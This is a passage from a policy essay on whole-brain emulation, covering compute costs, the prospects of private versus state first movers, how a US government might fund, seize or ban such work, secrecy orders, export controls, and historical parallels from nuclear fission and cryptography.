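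Chinese groups have built some of the most ambitious models. BAAIWorm, from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, links a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces simple movement. The model's synapses are fixed, so it can't learn. In 2024, scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, in a project they call a digital twin brain. According to Schons, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of real speed.

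The Fudan model has about as many neurons as a human brain, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation, because no one has measured the wiring it would need to copy. It does show that a university with public backing can get computers of roughly the size an emulation would need. China's national brain project concentrates on cognition, brain disease and brain-inspired computing. No state has publicly made a human emulation its goal, although an intelligence agency paid for much of the largest map of mouse brain wiring. A secret program would be hard to rule out.

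### The case for a private first mover

Private groups have a motive that governments lack. Governments fund neuroscience to cure disease and understand the brain, and a good wiring diagram or statistical model may be enough for both. People who expect to die, and some who worry about AI, want an actual human emulation.

Philanthropists can be more patient than Congress, because a foundation with an endowment does not lose half its budget in two years when a law expires. Start-ups are much less likely to be patient, since venture funds usually want their money back within about ten years, and even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is two decades away. A patient first mover would have to be a foundation or a very rich individual.

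A private funder also needs no peer review, appropriation or agreement between ministries. Critics could change the course of the Human Brain Project because it spent public money, but they would have no such influence over a project funded by a billionaire. In the United States, the federal rules on research with human subjects mostly apply to research that the government funds or that supports an application to the Food and Drug Administration. That alone might make private money easier to use than public money for a project that recorded and then scanned a dying volunteer.

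In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former manager of MICrONS, the mouse project, calls for a private institute with at least $1 billion, permanent engineers and the freedom to start companies. He considers the fly connectome a lucky accident because three funders with different purposes paid for successive parts of it. He thinks a new US agency would face political obstacles, and that an international body like the particle physics laboratory CERN would take decades to agree on. He notes that MICrONS researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million and sold for $350 million.

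His argument is good for tools, but sales of $350 million would not keep a billion-dollar institute running for long. He predicts that his institute could support itself within a decade, partly by selling better AI, but in that market it would compete with companies that have a hundred times the money. Zanichelli and colleagues list a venture fund among their ideas for about $100 million and large philanthropic consortia among those for about $1 billion. For a human emulation, they imagine a coalition of governments, philanthropists and industry with more than $10 billion, in a decade or more. They estimate that the world has spent about $10 billion on basic neuroscience in the past twenty years.

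### If AI arrives first

The late 2040s are a long way off, and AI companies already automate parts of their own research. If AI systems can do most human work before anyone emulates a person, companies will have little commercial reason to build emulations, because each one would be a very expensive worker.

The cost comes from memory. A human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes. An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023, holds 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would fill about 12,500 to 37,500 of them. More detailed estimates, which add memory for learning and save some by dropping the weakest synapses, give a similar range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips per emulation. Newer chips hold more memory, so fewer would be needed.

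Updating 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which would occupy some 200,000 H100s. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so the software can leave a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculate in one step how far it has decayed in the meantime. This might reduce the processing 10- to 50-fold, enough to make memory the limit instead of processing speed. Programmers have tested this method on single chips but not on anything like a whole brain.

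With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. The emulation could not make up the difference by thinking faster. With current networks it might reach only five times human speed, because all the chips have to exchange spikes every tenth of a millisecond. The Fudan model was slow mainly because its processors were waiting for messages from one another. Running an emulation therefore takes one large, tightly connected cluster, which few organizations other than AI companies build.

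If the world has roughly 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 1 percent of them could run 10 to 40 human emulations or thousands of copies of an AI model.

AI companies are the most likely private first movers because AI would also make an emulation easier to build. Capable systems could take over tracing and proofreading, which would cost trillions at today's rates. They could also design the experiments on synapses and find faster ways to simulate molecules. Schons doubts that this would speed up the whole project much, because the work has dozens of steps in sequence and many of them involve handling tissue. Neurons would still take months to mature, the chemistry would take weeks, and a team would want to finish emulating a mouse before starting on a person.

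Even with AI that matched the best scientists, a human emulation would probably take more than a year and something like $10 billion in equipment. This is a guess that depends on several other guesses. No brain-mapping group could raise $10 billion, but a company that spends tens of billions a year on data centers could.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the best placed today to fund a human emulation. Google Research helped make the largest brain map so far and has the tracing software, Alphabet's start-up fund owns part of Flourish, and Google designs its own AI chips. Alphabet has never said it wants to emulate a person, and it may have no good reason to try. For almost any job, a purpose-built AI would be cheaper than an emulated human. A company that wanted to teach an AI human values could interview living people or train the AI on what they have written. An emulated adviser with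 slightly wrong synapse rules might be less trustworthy than an AI that its makers had tested for years.

Private money could still come from someone with a personal motive, such as a founder who wants to survive as an emulation, or from AI companies if governments agree to halt AI development. Under a halt, these companies would have idle computers, experienced engineers and a reason to look for another source of skilled labor, so emulation would be worth far more to them than it is now. But governments able to enforce a halt would already be monitoring the companies' computers, and a cluster of 20,000 chips is hard to hide.

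## Would a government take over, buy or ban a private leader?

If a private group takes the lead in brain emulation, the government of the country where it works can act before any other. From mildest to strongest, that government could pay for the work, buy shares, regulate, issue emergency orders, seize the project or prohibit it. In the United States, a likely host, the mild steps need no new law. Seizing a whole project would almost certainly take an act of Congress, and it would yield less than officials might hope, because much of the value lies in what the staff know. Banning the work would be legally simpler than seizing it, and much cheaper.

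### Contracts and shares

The US government already has some rights in this field because its agencies paid for much of the mapping. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a company that makes an invention with federal research money may keep the patent, but the government gets a free license to use the invention. Federal agencies can also use patented inventions that they did not fund, and the owner can sue only for reasonable payment. Neither rule covers a privately funded method that its owner keeps secret, and a method for working out how neurons behave from how they look might well fall into this category.

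Buying shares has become a normal tool of US policy. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded as grants. A month earlier the Defense Department had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals, becoming its largest shareholder. In November the Commerce Department agreed to invest $50 million in Vulcan Elements, a start-up that makes rare-earth magnets. The Vulcan investment is fourteen times Eon's seed round, so buying into an emulation start-up would be a small transaction by recent standards.

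Owning shares does not by itself give a government control. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on nearly everything. The government gained more control over US Steel without paying anything. In June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, it received a "golden share" that lets the president veto moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. With an emulation company, a veto over moving the laboratory or selling its method would matter more to a government than a tenth of the profits.

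Politicians on both the left and the right have proposed public stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump has proposed one, although the White House has not disclosed its size or how the government would use it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their equity. A new company would owe the tax once its annual AI sales reached $200 million. An emulation start-up with nothing to sell would stay below that threshold, which could be the case the whole time it was building its lead.

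### Regulation and emergency orders

Regulators often apply existing rules to new activities. In 2003 Michigan ordered the Cryonics Institute to stop operating, and the next year it licensed the institute as a cemetery. An emulation project would involve rules on body donation, assisted dying and laboratory safety, and a hostile state government could use any of them to delay it for a long time.

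Washington has a stronger tool when a company has foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses. Since 2018 it has also reviewed some minority investments in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data. The president can block a deal or undo it years later. The committee could keep a foreign state's fund out of Eon or Flourish, but it has no power over a company whose owners are all American and cannot stop a foreign laboratory from hiring a company's staff.

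The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to American owners too. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of its other orders, and demand information about the company's work. In October 2023 President Biden used the second power to make AI developers report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

An emulation laboratory would be a poor target for compulsory orders. Congress excluded employment contracts from the Act's priority power, so the president can't use it to make researchers keep working. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, which would protect a laboratory with no product unless the department overrode the refusal. The Act is better suited to the laboratory's suppliers. A president could use it to direct microscopes and chips to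 a government program first, which would delay deliveries to a private leader.

A dispute in 2026 shows how officials behave when a private company holds a technology they want on their own terms. The AI company Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals opinion. MeriTalk reports that around this time Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic. He instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

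Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the courts split. In August Judge Lin of a federal district court blocked the measures taken under one of them, finding that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also thought it contradictory to call a product a security threat days after proposing to compel its supply. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot inspect them as it would hardware. A lawyer could make the same argument about an emulated brain.

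Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the government lost the use of the product. Exclusion is a serious punishment for a company that sells to the military and its contractors, but it would not hurt a foundation or a billionaire's private laboratory with no government customers. The Defense Department could turn to other AI suppliers. If only one company could emulate a person, officials would have no substitute and a much stronger reason to compel the company.

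### Seizure and its price

In 1952, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress, because a strike threatened weapons production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. A 1948 military draft law still permits the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but only for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program, and no emulation laboratory makes such goods.

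If Congress authorized a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which courts usually set at fair market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose, so the government would owe money for a secret method as well as for the microscopes.

The US government might not owe much if it took over a private leader. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat that the government had requisitioned in wartime, the Supreme Court held that the owner could not claim the part of the price that came from the government's own urgent need for tugs. A secret emulation method with few private buyers could therefore have a low legal price, however badly the government wanted it. A leader whose investors had already valued it in the billions would have a stronger claim, because it could point to what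 they had paid.

A ban is cheaper still, because a government that prohibits an activity for public safety normally owes the affected owners nothing. When Kansas outlawed making beer in the 1880s, a brewer named Mugler argued that the state owed him for the lost value of his brewery, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Modern courts make exceptions, mostly for land that a rule leaves worthless. A government that fears brain emulation more than it wants the technology therefore has a financial reason to ban the work instead of taking it over.

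### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the clearest American example of a state monopoly over a new technology. It transferred the wartime bomb program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the Commission the exclusive owner of facilities that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. All existing and future fissionable material in the country became the Commission's property, with compensation for existing owners. Congress also barred patents on atomic weapons and revoked existing ones, again with compensation.

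The US government's monopoly on nuclear reactors ended after eight years, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own them under license. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so the monopoly no longer kept the technology from other countries, and companies wanted to sell electricity.

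Congress could nationalize atomic energy easily in 1946 because the government had paid for almost all of it. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide had built or run plants under contract, so there was no private leader to take over. The Atomic Energy Commission could also control a physical bottleneck, since nobody can make a bomb without uranium or plutonium. Neither condition holds for emulation. Private groups might own the decisive part, and the brain maps are already public. The closest equivalent to fissionable material is a computing cluster big enough to run a human emulation, and companies own thousands of the same kind of chips for other purposes.

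The exception for small reactors is easier to copy. A legislature could let anyone emulate the brains of worms, flies and fish but require a license for anything close to a human brain. Neuron count would be a reasonable boundary, because a human brain has hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons as a fly's.

### Would officials notice, and would they act?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a government would probably try to nationalize any project on its territory that seemed close to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human level. He was unsure whether officials would notice such a project in time. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking for one in 2014, though he expected them to start once respected scientists commonly believed that a breakthrough was near. Even then they might miss an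 AI project, because a small team could make a theoretical advance with little equipment.

Emulation should be easier to spot, and Bostrom expected it to need a large project with many kinds of expertise. The work takes thousands of microscopes, which only a few manufacturers make, and then a large computing cluster. Officials at IARPA and NIH also know most of the people in the field because their agencies have funded them. They could still miss a method for inferring neurons' behavior, which a small team might develop using public data. False alarms are also a problem. An official who believed Eon's March 2026 announcement would have thought that a start-up had already uploaded an animal.

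Officials would then have to conclude that the project was worth taking over. Emulating a mouse or a single human would bring prestige and scientific knowledge, but the power Shulman described would require cheap copies. A government might therefore notice the first human emulation and still see no reason to own it.

The argument over AI laboratories has gone further. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of national project to build human-level AI and then superintelligence. He argued that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, that start-ups could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive should command it. He expected something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Lockheed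 Martin than a literal seizure, perhaps through a joint venture of the leading companies.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, gave a different forecast in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They thought full public ownership unlikely because the government could meet its security goals at less cost by tightening control gradually. The measures they list include security requirements, oversight of research and computing, influence over company decisions, and defense contracts. They expected officials to choose among these as the perceived danger grew, without announcing a takeover.

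So far, events fit Cheng and Katzke's view better. The sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence say that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, yet the leading laboratories were still private in December 2026. The US government has talked about buying shares, and it fought Anthropic over contract terms. But this evidence is about a government with several competing suppliers, and Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed.

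Some of his premises apply to emulation better than others. The worry about spies applies well, since someone could steal a method that fits in a few files. The military premise holds only if copies are cheap, and his timetable doesn't apply if human emulation is two decades away. His concern about private command is stronger for emulation than for AI. If Shulman is right about armies and police forces made of loyal copies, a legislature would have good reason not to let either a private owner or a president control the means to create them.

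Soft nationalization works on companies that depend on the state. An AI company needs permits for data centers, export licenses and often federal contracts, so officials could get most of what they wanted from it without a fight. A rich individual who buys microscopes and rents computers needs much less from the state.

### What there would be to take

The staff are the most valuable part of any project and the hardest to seize. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor, and the field is so small that a handful of resignations could leave the government with machines that no one could use well. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided this problem by keeping the University of California as the contractor at Los Alamos, so the scientists there had a familiar employer. Any government that wanted a working emulation project would probably have to make a similar arrangement, which would amount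 to buying the project instead of seizing it.

Scans and models are easier to take, because officials can copy them. But the owner might be able to send them abroad first, depending on their size. A compressed scan of a human brain would fill about 10 exabytes, which would take 25 years to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, or more than 300,000 drives of 30 terabytes each to ship. The finished emulation, at 1 to 3 petabytes, would cross the same line in one to three days. A government that waited until the emulation was running could therefore secure the scan and find that a copy of the emulation was already abroad.

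A government would have less reason to acquire preserved bodies, since one with a working scanner could recruit its own volunteers and avoid the scandal. Nectome's clients are legally research donors, however, and American courts have been unsympathetic to donors who later want to direct how their tissue is used. In *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that patients who had donated samples for cancer research could not have them transferred to their surgeon's new employer. A state that acquired the legal owner of the bodies might likewise be free to ignore the clients' wishes about where their remains should go. The instruction to cremate the bodies if seizure looked likely would protect the clients only if someone carried it out in time.

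Running emulations raise a harder legal question, which is whether they are property or persons. No American law treats an emulation as a person, and the donor is legally dead. If courts regard an emulation as property, a government could pay for it, copy it and put the copies to work. If they regard it as a person, the Thirteenth Amendment would bar both the company and the state from owning it. The government could then remove it from the company, as it might remove a captive, and the company would have no claim to compensation because it never lawfully owned the emulation.

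This gives owners mixed incentives. A company that wanted to sell an emulation's labor would argue that the emulation was software. If the same company expected a seizure, it might argue that the emulation was a person, because a person is much less useful to a government than a program is. The emulation's own view might matter most in practice. A copied researcher who objected to the takeover could refuse to work. Officials could restart the copy from an earlier state, but they would be doing to a possible person something close to what slaveholders did.

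### Buying early, bargaining late

A government could buy control most cheaply before anyone knows which company will lead. Investors in a seed round usually get between a tenth and a quarter of a company, so Eon's $3.5 million round suggests the company was worth $14 million to $35 million. Suppose officials thought each such company had a one-in-fifty chance of becoming the leader. Buying fifty of them, far more than exist, at $35 million each would cost $1.75 billion, which is less than Flourish's 2026 valuation of $2.5 billion.

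Buying the company outright would be a clumsy way to use this advantage. Scientists who joined a start-up to upload people might leave within months if it became a government office, and an early company has few secrets to protect. A small investment would do more, because the government could ask in return for regular reports, a say over foreign buyers, and the right to match any later offer. Founders short of money would probably agree, since they would have little reason to expect the terms to matter. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that the CIA helped create in 1999, already takes small stakes in start-ups for similar reasons. Its investments include Colossal Biosciences, which wants to bring back the woolly mammoth.

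Once a private leader could emulate a human, officials would have to offer it something in return for its cooperation, such as computing power, a long contract or protection from prosecution. Its staff would know things nobody else did. It could threaten to publish its method, which would destroy any exclusive advantage the government hoped to gain, and it could send a finished model overseas in days. It would also have investors, lawyers and probably friends in Congress.

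Moving the operation abroad would be much harder than moving the files, because the emulation needs a large cluster to run on. Building one takes a year or more, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to many countries. A country that hosted the project would gain the same power over it that the owner had left to escape. Entrepreneurs have tried to escape regulation by operating in Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras where companies sell experimental medical treatments. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2024.

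A late leader is therefore better able to bargain with a government than to escape its control. It could probably get a good price and some say over how the government used the technology, but a government that controls the leader's electricity and chips can shut it down.

### Bans that follow a stunt

A private company can provoke a ban with a very small experiment, as the start-up Make Sunsets did in Mexico. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" for putting sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. In April 2022 its founder, Luke Iseman, released two balloons in Baja California, each carrying less than 10 grams of the gas, far too little to affect the climate. He did not know whether either balloon had reached the stratosphere. *MIT Technology Review* reported the launches that December, and in January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced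 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. The ministry objected that the company had given no notice and had not sought the consent of the government or nearby communities.

After Mexico acted, Make Sunsets moved to Nevada and was launching balloons near Reno within weeks. Tennessee banned the practice in 2024 and Florida in 2025, but no federal ban followed. The balloons had done no measurable harm, and Mexico acted to avoid setting an unwelcome precedent. The first company to claim a human upload could provoke the same reaction, even if its claim were as weak as Eon's.

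Human cloning is a closer biological parallel. In January 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would open a cloning clinic in the United States, although he had no laboratory and little money. The Food and Drug Administration responded that no one could clone a person without its permission. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty protocol against human cloning the same month, after a year of work prompted by Dolly the sheep. The US Congress debated a ban for years but never passed one, partly because members disagreed over whether it should cover embryos for research. A bill on emulation could stall in the same way if neuroscientists feared that it would cover their models of fly brains.

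### Would a superintelligence ban cover an emulated human?

Members of Congress have proposed bills on superintelligence that could apply to emulations, though they were clearly thinking of AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers of large AI systems to submit them for government testing before release or pay at least $1 million a day, but it would not ban anything outright. The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, would run the tests and draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

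Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further a year later with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Besides superintelligence itself, their bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any AI system with even one "precursor" trait, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists more of these traits. The table applies the main tests in both bills to an emulated adult.

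| Bill | Test | Would an emulated adult meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | makes decisions for "human-defined objectives" | doubtful for someone pursuing their own goals, likelier for a copy that an employer assigns to a task |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | more than 10²⁶ operations used in training | unclear, since engineers build an emulation mainly from a scan |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | matches human performance across most domains | unclear, since no single person is good at most things |
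| Sanders–Casar | can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | yes, for a copy of a good AI researcher |
| Sanders–Casar | can deceive humans | yes, for almost anyone |
| Sanders–Casar | can modify its own functions | yes, if it can edit its own files |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would probably miss most emulations. Its phrase about human-defined objectives, which also appears in the definition of AI in existing federal law, fits an uploaded person badly. An emulation that updated every synapse at every time step would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass the bill's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 83 days, but a court would have to decide whether a mind that learns while it runs is "training". The bill also defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could run emulations in-house without breaking the rule on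 release.

The Sanders–Casar bill would reach much further if a court accepted that an emulation is an AI system. Because most adults can lie, the precursor clause alone would make it a crime to develop or fund a human emulation, which would cover philanthropists as well as companies. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence matters less. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might cover a faithful copy of a capable person. Roll Call describes the bill they introduced as covering AI that exceeds human cognition, which would leave out an accurate copy running at ordinary speed. Neither version would cover a cryonics company, because a frozen brain is inactive.

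Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new federal agency they proposed would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If that provision were applied to an emulated person, it could mean killing someone who had broken no law. A legislature that wanted to ban emulation would need separate rules for emulations that were already running, and neither bill has any.

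Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a president who thinks that way is more likely to invest in a leading emulation company than to close it. If the first human emulation comes in the 2040s, a different government will make that choice, quite possibly within weeks of an alarming company announcement.

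## Would a private lead make the work secret?

A private lead would probably make the last steps of emulation secret, mostly because the leader would choose to hide them. The maps and methods that are already public can't be hidden. Governments can also impose secrecy on private inventors, but a leader willing to publish can get around the main US tools, which are secrecy orders on patent applications and export controls.

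### Why a leader would publish or hide

Brain mapping is still an open field, though the start-ups share much less than the laboratories that made the big maps. Such a field can close quickly once its products become valuable, as happened with language models. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in detail in 2020. Three years later, after ChatGPT's success, it left the model's size and training method out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety.

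A private leader benefits most from publishing while it is small. Many of the people it wants to hire are academics who expect to write papers. Outsiders can't check an emulation without the model and the recordings used to test it, so a company that hides both will struggle to convince anyone that its emulation works. If a company publishes a good test or data format, the rest of the field may also adopt it, which gives the company's own staff a head start.

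Secrecy benefits the leader once it has something that others could copy quickly, above all a method for inferring how neurons behave from how they look. It could patent the method instead, but a patent lasts only 20 years from filing. A patent filed in 2028 would expire in 2048, about when Schons expects the first human emulation. The patent office also normally publishes applications after 18 months, and a laboratory in a country where the patent has no force could then copy the method. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

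Patents are most useful to a company that wants to license its method, because buyers want to see an invention before they pay and, without a patent, may not pay once they have seen it. An emulation company could run the method in-house and sell only the results, so it would need a patent less. A trade secret doesn't expire, but the law doesn't protect it against someone who independently finds the same method. Staff also take secrets with them when they leave, and Eon and E11 Bio are both in California, where courts won't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

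A private leader that fears a ban should keep its results secret, because bans tend to follow publicity, as the solar geoengineering company Make Sunsets found in Mexico. A leader that fears seizure might do better to publish its method, so that seizing the project would not give the government exclusive control of the method. Publishing would destroy much of a company's value, so only a nonprofit or a donor who mainly wants emulation to exist is likely to do it.

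At stage four, when copies are cheap, a company could hide the emulations themselves. Customers already buy work from AI systems without knowing what runs behind the interface, so the company could sell its emulations' labor as an AI product. Its chip orders and electricity bills would look like any other AI company's.

### How the government can silence an inventor

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep a private person's invention secret. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the procedure, which begins when someone applies for a patent.

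1. Staff at the patent office screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is classified. The 1971 version included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats, according to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*.
2. The office shows anything worrying to the Defense Department or another defense agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.
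3. The inventor may not publish the invention or describe it to anyone without permission, and receives no patent while the order lasts. Willful disclosure can bring two years in prison.
4. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it as often as it likes. During a war or a declared national emergency it continues without renewal. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 that kept orders in force this way until the late 1970s.

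An inventor can petition for release, but the patent office forwards the petition to the defense agency for a decision, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, usually without knowing why the agency objected.

Inventors under a secrecy order can claim compensation once the patent office finds that it would otherwise have granted the patent. The agency that requested the order may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor must sue for the rest. Losses are hard to prove when no buyer was allowed to see the invention. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

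At the end of September 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures published in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors. Only 76 of the 674 orders issued from fiscal 2020 to 2024 were imposed on private inventors, and none of those 76 were issued in fiscal 2024.

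An agency could plausibly argue that a method for emulating people belongs under such an order. But the Act applies only to inventions in patent applications, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps its method as a trade secret. A leader that wants openness can publish before applying for a patent. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, said in 1979 that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if an inventor had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. US law gives inventors a year after publication to file. Nestor warns, however, that publishing first may lose them their patent rights in countries with stricter rules, such as China.

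Ordinary classification doesn't cover independent private work, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data is the main exception, since the Atomic Energy Act treats it as secret whoever creates it. Congress would have to pass a similar law for emulation. The government could more simply offer the leading group a classified contract, which would bring the work it covers under government control with the group's consent.

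### When knowledge counts as an export

Export controls apply to know-how as well as equipment. Under US law, an American company that gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee inside the United States is treated as having exported it, as the law firm Dorsey's *New Export Controls on Neurotechnology* (2021) explains. The company may need a license before that employee can start work. These rules would quickly affect brain mapping, because its teams recruit worldwide and many of its projects cross borders.

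The rules mostly exempt published information and research that scientists intend to publish. Controls on emulation would therefore apply to whatever a company had kept private but not to the public connectomes. They would also give companies a reason to be more secretive, since a careless conversation with a foreign colleague could become an offense.

The United States has considered export controls on *brain-computer interfaces*, devices that connect a living brain to a machine, since 2018, when the Commerce Department listed them as a possible target. About 13 commenters discussed interfaces in that first round. Some warned that broad controls would slow medical research or drive it abroad, and one pointed out that other countries already had the technology. In 2021 the department asked for comments again, including on whether interfaces could give the United States or an adversary a "qualitative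 military or intelligence advantage" (Federal Register, 2021). It held a two-day conference in 2023. Neurotech Reports' *Government strategy is shaping the global brain computer interface race* says that the department still has no final rule.

The department can already restrict sales to particular buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes a US company that sold equipment to Chinese organizations on a government blacklist. The equipment records single neurons in animals, and emulation researchers need such recordings. An interface rule would therefore affect recording brain activity, the first step of emulation, more than the later mapping and modeling. Software that runs a copy of a dead person's brain doesn't connect to a living brain, so it would probably fall outside the definition.

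The Treasury has moved faster on investment, proposing on October 22, 2026 to bar Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop brain-computer interfaces, with no exception for civilian uses. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) reports that the proposed ban also includes bioinformatics tools and laboratory automation, so it might cover a Chinese company that makes brain-mapping software. China also announced in October that companies would have to register before exporting 40 more products, some of them in AI and biotechnology, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

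### Szilard and Joliot-Curie

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. He patented the idea and tried to give the patent to the British government so that it would stay secret. The War Office saw no need, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936. Britain did not publish it until 1949.

That secret was easy to keep because few people believed the idea would work. In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released more neutrons. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on the same question in Paris, and suggested that they consider withholding their results.

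Physicists in New York and Paris both found the extra neutrons in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi asked an American journal to hold their papers, but Joliot-Curie's group published its first result that month. When Szilard's colleagues pressed the French to stop, the French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about related work. The New York physicists gave up and published. On April 22 the French reported that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The figure was too high, but it suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

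Secrecy worked better after war began in Europe. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee that asked journals to hold back papers on fission. One result they withheld was Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got discouraging results and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy delayed them, since purifying graphite would have been expensive anyway.

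The silence also suggested that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained much of the design.

### Cryptography in 1977 and 1978

In the mid-1970s American academics began publishing strong methods of encryption, a subject that intelligence agencies had largely kept to themselves. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, that presenting such work at international meetings might break arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Martin Hellman, a professor there, presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October.

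At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented the RSA cipher, which later protected much of the internet's traffic. *Scientific American* had offered its readers copies of their paper. MIT paused the mailing while its lawyers studied the rules, then sent the copies out. A journal published the paper in February 1978.

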